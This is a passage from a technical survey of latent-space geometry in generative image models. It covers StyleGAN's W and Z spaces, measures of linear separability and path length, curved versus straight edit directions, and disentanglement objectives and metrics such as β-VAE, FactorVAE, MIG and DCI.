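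Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, used missing combinations of this kind to argue for StyleGAN's second latent space. Every region of Z has to generate an image, and each combination of factors must appear as often as it does in the training data. If the data contains no long-haired men, the map from Z to images has to curve so that no part of Z produces them. A path through Z that changes only hair length may then have to bend.

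In W space, training determines how the codes spread out. The mapping network, the eight layers that turn z into w, can leave a region of W empty, so the directions for gender and hair length can be straight and perpendicular even if no code lands where long-haired men would be. Karras and colleagues suggest that training favours this arrangement because realistic images should be easier to generate from a disentangled code. But an edit in W can then reach a region where the generator has had no training. That may be why two GANSpace edits that otherwise combined well in StyleGAN2 failed to produce a masculine child.

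Generators sometimes produce combinations of features that were missing from their training data. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) trained GANs and VAEs on synthetic pictures that contained only some combinations, such as red cubes but no yellow ones. When the training set had few combinations, such as 20, the models reproduced only those, but with more, such as 80, they also generated new ones. The pressure to curve should therefore be strongest when the data contains few combinations, although Zhao and colleagues examined only the images, not the layout of the codes. Karras and colleagues note that artificial datasets for disentanglement research usually include every combination equally often, which hides the problem.

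### Is W space straighter than Z space?

Karras and colleagues proposed two measures that need neither an encoder nor known factors. The first, linear separability, is close to InterFaceGAN's boundary test. They generated 200,000 faces, labelled them with 40 classifiers trained on CelebA's attributes, and for each attribute discarded the half on which the classifier was least confident. They then fitted a linear support vector machine to the codes. If Xᵢ is the side of the boundary on which a code falls and Yᵢ is the classifier's label for attribute i, the score is

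exp(Σᵢ H(Yᵢ|Xᵢ))

where H(Yᵢ|Xᵢ) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once one knows the side. Perfect boundaries give a score of 1. Useless boundaries for 40 balanced attributes would give 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

The second measure, perceptual path length, records how fast the image changes during interpolation:

E[d(G(z_t), G(z_{t+ε}))/ε²], with ε = 0.0001

The points z_t and z_{t+ε} are close together on an arc between two random codes, and d measures the perceptual difference between their images using a network trained to classify photographs. Because d behaves like a squared distance, it is divided by ε². In W, where norms aren't fixed, the path is a straight line. A lower value means that the image changes less from step to step, but this may only be because the generator's faces vary less, a caveat that also applies to Karmali and colleagues' score.

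For generators trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 faces from Flickr, the results were as follows. Lower is better in both columns.

| Generator | Space | Path length | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, no mapping network | Z | 412.0 | 10.78 |
| Traditional, with mapping network | Z | 896.2 | 170.29 |
| Traditional, with mapping network | W | 324.5 | 6.52 |
| Style-based, no mapping network | Z | 283.5 | 9.88 |
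| Style-based, with mapping network | W | 234.0 | 3.79 |

The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison because they describe the same network. W is far better than Z on both measures, but the exponential exaggerates the difference in separability. Averaged over the 40 attributes, the remaining uncertainty is 0.128 nats in Z and 0.047 in W. For a balanced attribute, that would mean the boundary is wrong for about 2.8 per cent of codes in Z and 0.8 per cent in W. Since these codes are also from the half of the images with the clearest labels, Z is still quite linear for the attributes it stores.

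The table also shows that adding a mapping network makes Z itself worse. The traditional generator's Gaussian codes scored 10.78 without one and 170.29 with one, since the mapping network could undo any warping before the generator used the code. Comparisons between Z and W inside StyleGAN therefore overstate the damage that a Gaussian prior necessarily does. A fairer estimate compares Z in a generator without a mapping network to W in a generator with one. Those scores are 10.78 and 6.52 for the traditional design, and 9.88 and 3.79 for the style-based one.

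Path length also depends on other parts of the design. A style-based generator with a mapping network but no separate noise inputs had a path length of 446.2 in W, longer than the traditional generator's 412.0 in Z. When Karras and colleagues added random noise at each layer to supply details such as the placement of individual hairs, path length fell to 200.5, while separability barely changed, from 3.61 to 3.54. Much of the improvement in path length thus seems to come from removing fine detail from the latent code rather than from straighter attribute directions.

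Measurements at the ends of the paths support the idea that W contains empty regions. In the traditional generator with a mapping network, the path length in W was 212.2 near the endpoints, which are actual outputs of the mapping network, and 324.5 over whole paths. In Z, the two figures were almost equal. Straight lines in W appear to cross regions that the network rarely or never reaches, where the images change faster.

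*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) compares the spaces of StyleGAN2 on three other scores, each with a maximum of 1. "Disentanglement" is high if each coordinate captures at most one attribute, "completeness" is high if each attribute depends on at most one coordinate, and "informativeness" is the accuracy with which a trained predictor recovers the attributes. For 31 face attributes, Z scored 0.31 for disentanglement, 0.21 for completeness and 0.72 for informativeness, while W scored 0.54, 0.57 and 0.97. The first two scores are little evidence about straight directions in Z, because they depend on the coordinate axes, and the Gaussian prior is the same in every direction. Informativeness is more relevant, but Wu and colleagues measured it only on images that scored in the top or bottom 2 per cent for each attribute. *LatentSwap3D* (2022) reports that W also scores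 better than Z in EG3D, a GAN that generates 3D faces.

### When the data comes in separate groups

Missing combinations leave one region of the data empty, but in some datasets, such as handwritten digits, the images fall into entirely separate groups with no natural images in between. A Gaussian latent space is connected and a generator is a continuous function, so the generator's outputs must also form a connected set. Some codes will therefore produce images that belong to no group. *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (2022) treats this as a general limit on models that transform a standard Gaussian with a single deterministic function, which also describes a VAE's decoder.

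This limitation gives a reason to expect straight boundaries. Suppose two groups of images are separated by a gap of size g, and the generator can change an image by at most L for each unit by which the code moves. The codes for the two groups must then be separated by a strip at least g/L wide, and every code in the strip gives a bad image. The generator produces the fewest bad images when the boundary passes through as little probability as possible.

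A hyperplane through the origin separates two equally common groups with the least probability near the boundary. A thin strip around it contains a probability of 0.40 per unit of width. If the generator put one group in the slab |n·z| < 0.67, strips around the slab's two walls would together contain 0.64 per unit. If it put short codes in one group and long codes in the other, a thin shell around the spherical boundary would contain about 0.56. Whether or not the groups are balanced, no region of a given probability has a smaller boundary by this measure than a half-space. This result is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s.

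Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, extended the argument to m groups, using a recent theorem that applies when m ≤ d + 1. The best division gives the groups equally spaced directions and assigns each code to the group whose direction has the largest dot product with it. In a plane, three groups each get a wedge of 120 degrees. Ten digits need at least nine dimensions, and their directions are 96 degrees apart. Black, brown and blond hair can likewise have flat boundaries without overlapping, because each colour occupies a cone with several flat walls instead of a half-space with one.

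Issenhuth and colleagues prove that some generator with this layout is nearly optimal if the groups are equally common and suitably spaced, and the generator can change steeply enough. They do not prove that the layout is the only optimal one or that training will find it. To test whether training does find it, they generated images from random codes, labelled the images with a classifier and fitted a linear model to 100,000 of the codes. They also tested convexity by checking whether points between two codes of the same class belonged to that class. Precision in the table is the share of generated samples close enough to real ones. All figures are percentages except the length of the code.

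| Data | Groups | Length of code | Linear accuracy | Convexity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clusters | 100 | 100 | 78.5 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| MNIST digits | 10 | 64 | 90.4 | 98.7 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional GAN | 10 | 64 | 65.3 | 75.2 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10, transformer GAN | 10 | 256 | 70.7 | 84.3 | 72.8 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional GAN | 100 | 64 | 30.5 | 42.1 | 64.3 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object. The linear models do far better than guessing, which would be right 10 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1 per cent on CIFAR-100. Still, only the digits come close to flat boundaries. Some of the error may come from wrong labels, because the classifier that supplied them was only 80 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10 and 62 per cent on CIFAR-100. The theorem doesn't apply to CIFAR-100, because a 64-number code allows at most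 65 groups.

Wider generators produced more precise images and had straighter boundaries. Across widths, precision and linear accuracy correlated at 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100. Width could improve both without one causing the other, so Issenhuth and colleagues also imposed the layout. They rejected codes near the boundaries during training and, early in training, added a term that ties each cone to its own images. On CIFAR-10, the transformer GAN's precision rose from 72.8 to 74.9 per cent, although another measure of image quality got slightly worse. The layout seems to help a little, but rejecting codes makes the prior non-Gaussian.

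The spacing of the groups also affects how the code space divides. When Issenhuth and colleagues trained a GAN on three groups that lay almost in a row, the code space divided along two parallel planes, as in the example with long-haired women, short-haired women and men. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) avoids the gap problem by using several generators, so that each can learn its own group. A single generator could also receive a discrete code along with the Gaussian one.

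For many attributes, images do not fall into separate groups. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) divides the attributes in CelebA and DeepFashion into "spectrum-based" attributes, which have many images near the classifier's boundary, and attributes which have few. Even when there is a gap between groups, generators may fill it if it is small. Zhao and colleagues trained models on discs that were either 30 or 40 per cent red, and the models most often produced discs that were 35 per cent red, which never occurred in the training data. When the training discs were 30 or 90 per cent red, the distribution of generated discs kept two separate peaks.

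Where a wide gap remains between groups, it favours flat boundaries but makes steering less even. *Learning disconnected manifolds* (2020) describes a region of steep gradients between groups, where a small change in the code changes the image a lot. If glasses behaved like this, moving along their direction would change little until the code came near the boundary, and then the whole frame would appear within a short distance.

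## Where do linear directions fail?

Moving a code along a latent direction can cause sudden jumps near a boundary. It can also change unintended attributes, or stop changing the intended one however far the code moves. The best direction can also differ from one code to another. These problems count against linear steering, but some of the evidence reflects how researchers fitted the directions, or which photographs the generator learned from, rather than how the generator arranges its codes.

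### Does the data or the generator mix attributes?

Adding eyeglasses to a generated face often ages it too. This may be because glasses and age are correlated in the training photographs and the correlation affects the fitted direction, in which case fitting the direction on a better-chosen sample should reduce the aging. The other possibility, and the only one that is entanglement in the model, is that the generator itself ties glasses to age, so that no fixed vector changes the glasses alone.

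To tell the two apart, Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues balanced their samples as White had done with VAE codes (*Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls*, 2021). They used a classifier to label a million Progressive GAN images for glasses, gender, smile and age, and discarded images with low-confidence labels. They then drew 1,000 codes so that all 16 combinations of the four attributes were about equally common. As in the VAE work, the direction for each attribute was the difference between two mean codes. They moved 2,000 codes a fixed distance along each direction and recorded how the four attribute scores changed.

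InterFaceGAN fitted a direction for glasses to an unbalanced sample. Moving along this direction changed the glasses score by 0.39, but it also changed the gender score by 0.34 and the age score by 0.29, making faces more masculine and older. A direction fitted to a balanced sample changed the glasses score by 0.32 and the gender and age scores by 0.07 each. Balancing therefore removed about four fifths of the effect on gender and three quarters of the effect on age, but it also somewhat weakened the effect on glasses.

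The table extends this to all four directions. Each figure is the total size of the unintended changes divided by the total size of the intended ones, calculated from Doubinsky and colleagues' scores.

| Space | InterFaceGAN | InterFaceGAN with projection | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, Z | 1.13 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| StyleGAN, Z | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| StyleGAN, W | 0.82 | – | 0.56 |

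Balancing cuts the ratio by about 60 per cent in the two Gaussian spaces and by about 30 per cent in W. With balanced samples, StyleGAN's Z and W spaces do equally well, so W's advantage on these four attributes seems to come mostly from being less sensitive to correlations in the sample.

In Progressive GAN, the balanced direction for age still changed the gender score by 0.13, almost as much as it changed the age score (0.14). This need not mean that the model entangles age and gender, because balancing on a yes-or-no label is imperfect. In the earlier two-number example, age is z₁ + z₂ and glasses appear when z₂ is positive. Suppose one balances the sample so that half the faces with glasses, and half of those without, are older than average. Among the older faces, those with glasses are still older on average than those without, and the same is true among the younger ones. The mean difference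 then points along (−0.55, 1), which ages the face 45 per cent as much as the unbalanced vector (0, 1) does, even though the vector (−1, 1) would change the glasses without changing age.

Doubinsky and colleagues had not expected their balanced directions to be nearly perpendicular, and suggested that independent controls may require this. The Gaussian prior offers a simpler explanation. If two attributes each appear in half the images, the mean codes of the four combinations lie along two perpendicular lines. Adding and subtracting these means gives nearly perpendicular directions even when the attributes' boundaries are far from perpendicular. With the cosine of 0.49 that Shen and colleagues found between age and gender, the cosine between the balanced directions would be −0.14. The shortest vectors that change one attribute and leave the other unchanged would have a cosine of −0.49 between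 them, so independent controls don't need to be perpendicular.

One can also avoid correlations by making pairs of images that differ in a single attribute. In *Everything is There in Latent Space*, Parihar, Dhiman and colleagues (2022) pasted the eyeglasses from one photograph onto another face, encoded that face with and without them, and subtracted one code from the other. The codes belong to the larger StyleGAN2 space, which has a separate w for each layer. Ten pairs were enough to estimate a direction, which they defined as the unit vector most closely aligned with all ten differences. Age can't be pasted on, so they used another model to make the faces older, and any other changes that model made to the faces would carry over into the direction.

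### Why are small edits weak evidence?

Suppose an attribute's score s(z) varies smoothly with the code. A Taylor expansion gives the effect of a step of size α along v:

s(z + αv) ≈ s(z) + α ∇s(z)·v + ½α² vᵀH(z)v

Here ∇s is the gradient of the score and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. When α is small, the last term is negligible and the score changes in proportion to α. The gradient therefore gives every smoothly varying attribute a direction at almost any code.

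If a mouth's curvature is z₁·e^(z₂), no single direction works everywhere. The gradient is (e^(z₂), z₁·e^(z₂)), which equals (1, 1) at the code (1, 0) and (1, −1) at (−1, 0), so the best directions for these two faces are at right angles. A short edit of either face would still look linear.

Small edits can be exactly linear in many networks. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* that a network built from ReLU or similar units divides its input space into regions and computes f(z) = A_p z + b_p within region p. Moving z by αv within a region therefore changes the output by exactly αA_p v, but the matrix A_p can be different in the next region.

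Smoothly adding a slight smile to one face is therefore evidence only that the generator is smooth. A better test is to apply the same vector to codes that are far apart and check whether it has the same effect. InterFaceGAN partly tests this by fitting one boundary to codes from the whole prior, since a direction that held only locally would classify codes poorly elsewhere.

### What do curved paths gain?

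If the best direction varies from place to place, a path that adjusts as it goes should do better than a straight one. Tzelepis, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2021), in *WarpedGANSpace*, obtain such paths from learned functions of the form

f(z) = Σᵢ aᵢ exp(−γᵢ‖z − sᵢ‖²)

Each term of f is a smooth hill or hollow of height aᵢ centred at the point sᵢ. The path always moves in the steepest uphill direction. A step of length ε replaces z with z + ε∇f(z)/‖∇f(z)‖, and the next step uses the gradient at the new code.

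The hills and hollows come in pairs with opposite heights and the same γ. For a pair with heights a and −a, centred at s and −s, the gradient approaches 4aγs as γ becomes small, which is the same vector at every code. Straight paths are therefore a special case that the model could learn if they worked best. Training follows Voynov and Babenko's method, with paths in place of fixed directions.

Tzelepis and colleagues compared their curved paths in Progressive GAN with straight ones of equal length. For each attribute, they chose the path along which it changed most consistently. The table shows how far the attribute changed. The number in brackets is the attribute's share of the path's total correlation with six properties: the five in the table and the person's identity. A share of 1 would mean none of the other five properties changed consistently.

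| Attribute | Curved path | Voynov and Babenko | GANSpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head turn | 43.7° (0.32) | 18.9° (0.24) | 17.7° (0.27) |
| Head tilt | 22.5° (0.38) | 8.3° (0.25) | 7.5° (0.38) |
| Smile score | 0.37 (0.61) | 0.28 (0.57) | 0.21 (0.55) |
| Race score | 0.06 (0.29) | 0.16 (0.31) | 0.10 (0.27) |
| Hair score | 0.28 (0.49) | 0.27 (0.36) | 0.15 (0.34) |

The curved paths turned and tilted heads more than twice as far. They were less successful at isolating attributes. GANSpace tied with them on tilt, and Voynov and Babenko's straight direction was better on race by both measures. The curved path for turning the head correlated more strongly with a change of identity (0.52) than with the turn itself. Tzelepis and colleagues also learned their paths from scratch, so some of the gain may come from better starting directions rather than from curvature.

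In *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) use labels instead. They train a small network on 30 latent codes per class to predict an attribute, take a short step along the gradient of its output, recompute the gradient and repeat. With a linear classifier w·z + b, the gradient would be w everywhere, so the path would be straight, as in InterFaceGAN. With a nonlinear classifier, the gradient can change from step to step, so the path can curve. Making a face older also tends to add glasses, so at each ageing step they compute the gradient for glasses and set the step to zero in the coordinates where that gradient is largest.

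They tested this on 3,000 StyleGAN2 faces close to the classifiers' decision boundaries, trying to change one of four attributes in each. An edit counted as a success only if the label for that attribute changed and the other three labels did not.

| Attribute changed | Chen and colleagues | InterFaceGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 69% | 59% |
| Eyeglasses | 66% | 59% |
| Age | 61% | 56% |
| Smile | 93% | 90% |

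This is a hard test because even a slight side effect can change a label near a boundary. The method did better on all four attributes, but more than a third of its age edits and about a third of its eyeglasses edits failed. It also differs from InterFaceGAN in using both curved paths and zeroed coordinates, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Curved paths may matter more over longer distances. Chen and colleagues report that as ageing edits grew larger, the straight directions became less accurate and also changed gender and glasses.

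### Which attributes need a curved path?

The need for a curved path is clearest when the aim is to keep something complicated constant. Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues, in *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)*, looked for ways to change a person's hairstyle without changing who the person appears to be. A face-recognition network describes identity with 512 numbers, so there is no single boundary to stay parallel to. At a given code, their method finds the step δz that changes the hair as much as possible while leaving identity nearly unchanged:

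maximise ‖J_hair δz‖², subject to ‖J_id δz‖² ≈ 0 and a fixed step length

J_hair and J_id are the Jacobians, the matrices of first derivatives, of the two descriptions with respect to the code.

The solution holds only near the starting code. In the Taylor expansion, the constraint removes the term proportional to α but not the one proportional to α², so doubling the length of a straight edit roughly quadruples the change in identity. Similarly, a point moving along a tangent to a circle of radius 1 is 0.005 units outside the circle after 0.1 units and 0.020 after 0.2. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore recompute the Jacobians after each step and correct the direction. On 50 faces, this preserved identity better than moving in a straight line and changed the hairstyles just as much.

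They found no such advantage for simpler attributes. For age, pose and smile, their local method did about as well as a fixed direction from a linear model, and for gender it failed more often. They explain that an attribute such as gender or eyeglasses hardly changes with small steps from most codes, so the gradient there is close to zero and can be obscured by noise. A linear model trained on codes from both sides of the boundary still gives a direction that crosses it. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest combining local and global directions.

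### How much do directions vary across W space?

Choi and colleagues measured the variation without choosing any attribute. The Jacobian J of StyleGAN2's mapping network at a code determines how w responds to small changes in z. A singular value decomposition gives pairs of perpendicular directions, uᵢ in Z and vᵢ in W, with

J uᵢ = σᵢ vᵢ

The vectors vᵢ with the largest σᵢ are the directions in which w varies most around that code. If W had the same layout everywhere, these vectors would span the same subspace at every code. Choi and colleagues compared the subspaces at 1,000 pairs of codes. One distance they used is ‖P − P′‖, where P and P′ are the projections onto the two subspaces. It is 0 if the subspaces coincide and 1 if one contains a direction perpendicular to all of the other.

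When two codes were 0.1 apart in Z, their local subspaces were close together. The local subspaces of two random codes were much farther apart, but still closer than two random subspaces. GANSpace's fixed components were closer to the local subspaces than the local subspaces of two random codes were to each other. So W space is warped, but its directions have something in common across codes, which GANSpace partly captures.

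This comparison involves only the mapping network, so it measures how the codes spread out in W, not how the image responds to w. The codes could lie on a curved sheet even if the rest of the generator responded linearly, and in the same way, to every w. A straight edit would then have the right effect at first but gradually move off the sheet, into a region where the generator has had no training. The images fit this account. GANSpace and SeFa's fixed directions gave good images with small steps, but the images degraded badly after 12 units. Images along local directions degraded less, and paths that Choi and colleagues corrected at each step were more stable still.

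### Where do directions run out?

A generator may also be unable to take an attribute any further, whichever path one chooses. *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* examines this in BigGAN with shifts, zooms and colour changes. For each transformation, the researchers looked for one vector w that minimises the average of

L(G(z + αw), edit(G(z), α))

where edit applies the transformation directly to the generated image, and L measures the difference between the two images. For comparison, they trained a small network to move the code by one short step at a time, which allows curved paths.

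Straight and curved paths gave similar results. Zooming along a straight path fell short of the target size but produced more realistic images. The researchers concluded that BigGAN roughly linearises these operations without being trained to.

They also argue briefly that a direction F(z), even if allowed to vary with the code z, must be constant. Two shifts of 5 pixels equal one of 10, so two steps of size α should end where one step of size 2α does. This requires F(z) = F(z + αF(z)). But the equation forces F to be constant only along each path. For example, F(z) = (cos z₃, sin z₃, 0) satisfies it, although codes with different values of z₃ move in different directions. The argument shows that each path is straight but not that all paths share a direction, so it does not establish linear steering.

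How far a transformation could go depended on the kind of object. A "redness" vector recoloured a jellyfish but left a goldfinch yellow, and another colour vector turned red sports cars blue but not fire engines. A Persian cat stopped growing partway through a zoom. To test whether the training photographs set these limits, the researchers measured how much brightness, position and size varied among the photographs in each of 100 categories, then how far BigGAN could change each property. The correlations between the two were:

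| Path | Brightness | Horizontal shift | Vertical shift | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Curved | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Objects that vary more in the training photographs are easier to change, even when the path through latent space is curved. Based on the squared correlations, this variability accounts for 8 to 36 per cent of the differences in how easily categories can be changed, so other factors must matter too. StyleGAN, for example, could produce green faces, which do not occur naturally in its training data.

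A direction's limited range is not by itself strong evidence against linear encoding. An object cannot keep moving once it reaches the edge of the picture, so no generator could respond equally to every step along an endless line. The same step also has different effects on a jellyfish and a goldfinch, which is a bigger problem for linear steering.

If the limit comes from the data, more varied data should relax it. The study tested this with a small GAN trained on handwritten digits. Adding shifted, zoomed and rotated digits to the training set made the edits more accurate, and training the generator and the direction together improved them further. But on CIFAR-10's photographs, none of the versions gave realistic edits, and joint training did worst. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues mention another approach, from work that replaced the Gaussian prior to keep straight paths out of regions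 with few codes.

### Attributes that need more than one direction

A single direction can represent "wearing glasses", but moving further along it does not produce the many different styles of glasses. Parihar and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of several styles, then sampled new directions around their average, which produced frames that were not among their examples. They did the same for hairstyles, where a single direction mostly changed hair length.

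Rotation needs more than one direction, even though the angle is a single quantity. Suppose a car turns through 360 degrees and its latent code returns to the starting point along with the image. The steps in the code must add up to zero, so they can't all point the same way.

The simplest code for the angle φ is (cos φ, sin φ). At φ = 0, the car's code is (1, 0), and adding a small multiple of (0, 1) turns the car anticlockwise. At φ = 180°, the code is (−1, 0), and adding the same vector turns the car clockwise. At φ = 90°, adding it doesn't turn the car. The cosine and sine are each linearly decodable, but the angle is not, as with hue in FLUX's autoencoder.

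A generator could instead wrap a line around the circle, so that every 3 units along one direction completed a turn. Adding the same vector to any code would then rotate every car by the same amount. But codes 3 units apart along that direction would produce the same view, and no weighted sum of the coordinates could give the angle, because the sum would keep growing after each full turn.

The experiments on rotation avoid this problem by covering only part of the circle at a time. *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* trained its rotation vectors on turns of up to 45 degrees in either direction, but still could not rotate a pizza. Chen and colleagues turned cars in stages of 45 degrees, with a separate class for each angle, so the gradient could point in a new direction at every stage. They still list car rotation among their failures because some edits were inconsistent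 with the car's three-dimensional shape.

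## Do models trained for disentanglement give each factor its own axis?

Researchers did not train the generators discussed so far to separate attributes, and looked for directions only after training. Other research changes the training objective so that each factor of variation should get its own coordinate. This requirement is stricter than linear decoding, so a model can fail to meet it and still have a straight direction for every factor.

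### What the new objectives add

β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in *Beta-VAE*, multiplies the VAE's KL term by a number β, usually greater than 1:

E_{z∼q(z|x)}[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

A larger β penalizes the code more for carrying information. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes this as constricting the capacity of the latent bottleneck. With little capacity, the model should first encode the factor that most reduces the reconstruction error, then the next, and so on. Researchers hoped it would use a separate coordinate for each factor.

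Averaged over the dataset, the KL term splits into two parts:

E_x[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))] = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The mutual information I(x; z) measures how much the code reveals about the image, and q(z) is the aggregate posterior. β-VAE penalises both parts. Kim and Mnih, who introduced FactorVAE in *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), argued that the extra penalty on the first is neither necessary nor desirable. FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts a different term:

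γ KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…q(z_d))

This divergence is the total correlation, which is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. For two Gaussian coordinates with correlation ρ, it equals −½ log(1 − ρ²), or 0.34 nats when ρ is 0.7. FactorVAE estimates it by training a discriminator to distinguish real codes from codes made by shuffling each coordinate separately across images, which removes any dependence between the coordinates.

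Coordinates can be independent without each corresponding to a single factor. Kim and Mnih point out that the total correlation would also be zero if only one coordinate depended on the image. It is also zero for the rotated code of the white square described earlier, where each coordinate mixes position with size.

InfoGAN applies a similar idea to GANs. It divides the generator's input into ordinary noise z and a small code c, and rewards the generator for making c recoverable from the image:

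min_{G,Q} max_D V(D, G) − β I(c; G(c, z))

Here V is the usual GAN value function. *Where and What?* (2021) explains that a second network, Q, learns to predict c from the image, which gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Without the mutual information term, the generator could produce images that don't depend on c. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) reports that the model separated writing style from digit shape in MNIST and found codes for hairstyles and eyeglasses in CelebA. But replacing c with an invertible function of c, such as a rotation, leaves the mutual information unchanged, so this reward does not favour one factor per coordinate either. In Kim and Mnih's comparison, a more stable variant of InfoGAN had weaknesses relative to the VAE methods.

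### Datasets with known factors

The easiest way to check whether a coordinate matches a factor is to use images that a program has drawn from a list of factors. dSprites contains images of simple two-dimensional shapes with five factors: shape (three values), size (six), orientation (40), and horizontal and vertical position. 3D Shapes contains 480,000 images of an object in a room, with six factors: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and viewing angle.

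These datasets include every combination of factors once, which makes them an easier test than photographs, where attributes such as age and eyeglasses are correlated.

### Two ways to score a code

*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) proposed the mutual information gap, or MIG. For each factor f_k, one finds the coordinate z_a that reveals most about it and the runner-up z_b. The score is the average gap over the K factors:

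MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(z_a; f_k) − I(z_b; f_k)] / H(f_k)

Dividing by H(f_k), the factor's entropy, puts each term between 0 and 1. A factor scores 1 if one coordinate determines it and no other coordinate contains any information about it.

DCI, from Eastwood and Williams, consists of three scores based on a predictor trained to recover each factor from the code. The method records how important each coordinate is for predicting each factor. A coordinate's *disentanglement* score is 1 minus the entropy of its importances for the different factors, with the importances rescaled to add up to 1 and the entropy rescaled to have a maximum of 1. The overall disentanglement score averages these values over coordinates, giving more weight to the more important ones. *Completeness* is the same calculation for one factor across the coordinates. *Informativeness* is the predictor's accuracy.

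The table gives these scores for three codes for two independent factors. In the third code, each factor has four values and its own coordinate, but the coordinate stores the values 1, 2, 3, 4 as 2, 4, 1, 3. The first column gives the share of a factor's variance that a linear probe can explain, where the probe is a weighted sum of the coordinates fitted to predict that factor.

| Code | Linear probe | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
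|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per coordinate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One factor per coordinate, values scrambled | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After the rotation, both coordinates have an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each factor. They are equally informative and equally important, so the gap is zero and the entropies are as large as possible, yet the linear probe still recovers both factors exactly. With the scrambled values, the correlation between the factor and its coordinate is zero, so the probe fails, but MIG is perfect because mutual information does not depend on the order of the values. The DCI scores require a predictor that can learn the scrambled order, such as one based on decision trees. A smooth decoder is unlikely to scramble values this badly, but neither a high nor a low MIG establishes whether the factors are linearly decodable.

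DCI also depends on the definition of importance. After a rotation of only 10 degrees, the disentanglement score is 0.39 if importance means the size of a linear weight and about 0.80 if it means the share of variance explained.

Some factors can't score well on MIG even in a sensible code. As the previous section showed for angles, a continuous code for a full circle needs two coordinates, such as the cosine and the sine. *From Core to Detail* (2026) found this kind of code in a normalizing flow trained on 3D Shapes, where each hue was spread evenly over two coordinates. The flow scored worse on MIG than three VAEs, but one version of it had the best DCI disentanglement of all the models. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026) notes that orientation in dSprites is also cyclic. The length of the cycle depends on the shape: a square looks the same after a quarter turn, and an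 ellipse after a half turn.

### Can the images determine the axes?

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can recover the factors from the images alone for every possible generator. They showed that if a code z has two or more coordinates, all independent, then there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, yet every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

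The proof constructs such a function in four steps:

1. Replace each coordinate with the probability of drawing a smaller value, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each uniform coordinate into a standard Gaussian one.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries. The Gaussian distribution doesn't change, but every new coordinate now mixes all the old ones.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1, to return to the original distribution.

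Locatello and colleagues use a reflection, A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a suitable vector of length 1. A 45-degree rotation also works. Suppose a square's position and size are both uniform between 0 and 1. A medium-sized square at the centre has the code (0.5, 0.5). Step 2 maps this to (0, 0), and step 4 returns it to (0.5, 0.5). Moving the square right to 0.84 without changing its size changes both coordinates of the final code. The code is (1, 0) after step 2, (0.71, 0.71) after the rotation and (0.76, 0.76) after step 4.

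A generator that undoes f before generating the image produces the same images as the original, with the same frequencies. An unsupervised method is trained only on the images, so it can't distinguish the two generators, and any representation it learns must be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

For a Gaussian prior, the f in the proof is a rotation or reflection, so any straight directions stay straight and lose only their alignment with the axes. Other functions that preserve the Gaussian distribution can bend them. One such function turns each two-number code about the origin by an angle equal to its norm. Codes on the same circle around the origin all turn by the same amount, so their distribution stays the same, but a straight direction becomes a spiral. The distribution of images therefore guarantees neither linear directions nor disentanglement.

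The theorem covers methods that must work for arbitrary generators, so a method could still succeed on real data if the generator behind that data suits the model's architecture, objective or optimiser. Locatello and colleagues call a model's preference for some generators over others an inductive bias, and argue that researchers should state it openly. Labels, groups of images that share a factor, the order of video frames, or interaction with the scene could also distinguish generators that produce the same distribution of still images. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2026) proves that factors can be recovered up to their order and sign if the generator's derivatives meet two conditions.

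### More than 12,000 trained models

Locatello and colleagues tested whether the existing methods had useful biases in practice by training β-VAE, FactorVAE and four related VAEs on seven datasets. They gave every model the same network architecture and ten latent coordinates, and tried six regularisation strengths (values of β, γ or the equivalent) for each method. They trained each combination 50 times, changing only the random seed, and scored the resulting 12,600 models on MIG, DCI disentanglement and four other metrics.

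No method was consistently best. On average, the choice of objective explained 37 per cent of the variance in scores. The objective and the regularisation strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41 per cent. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

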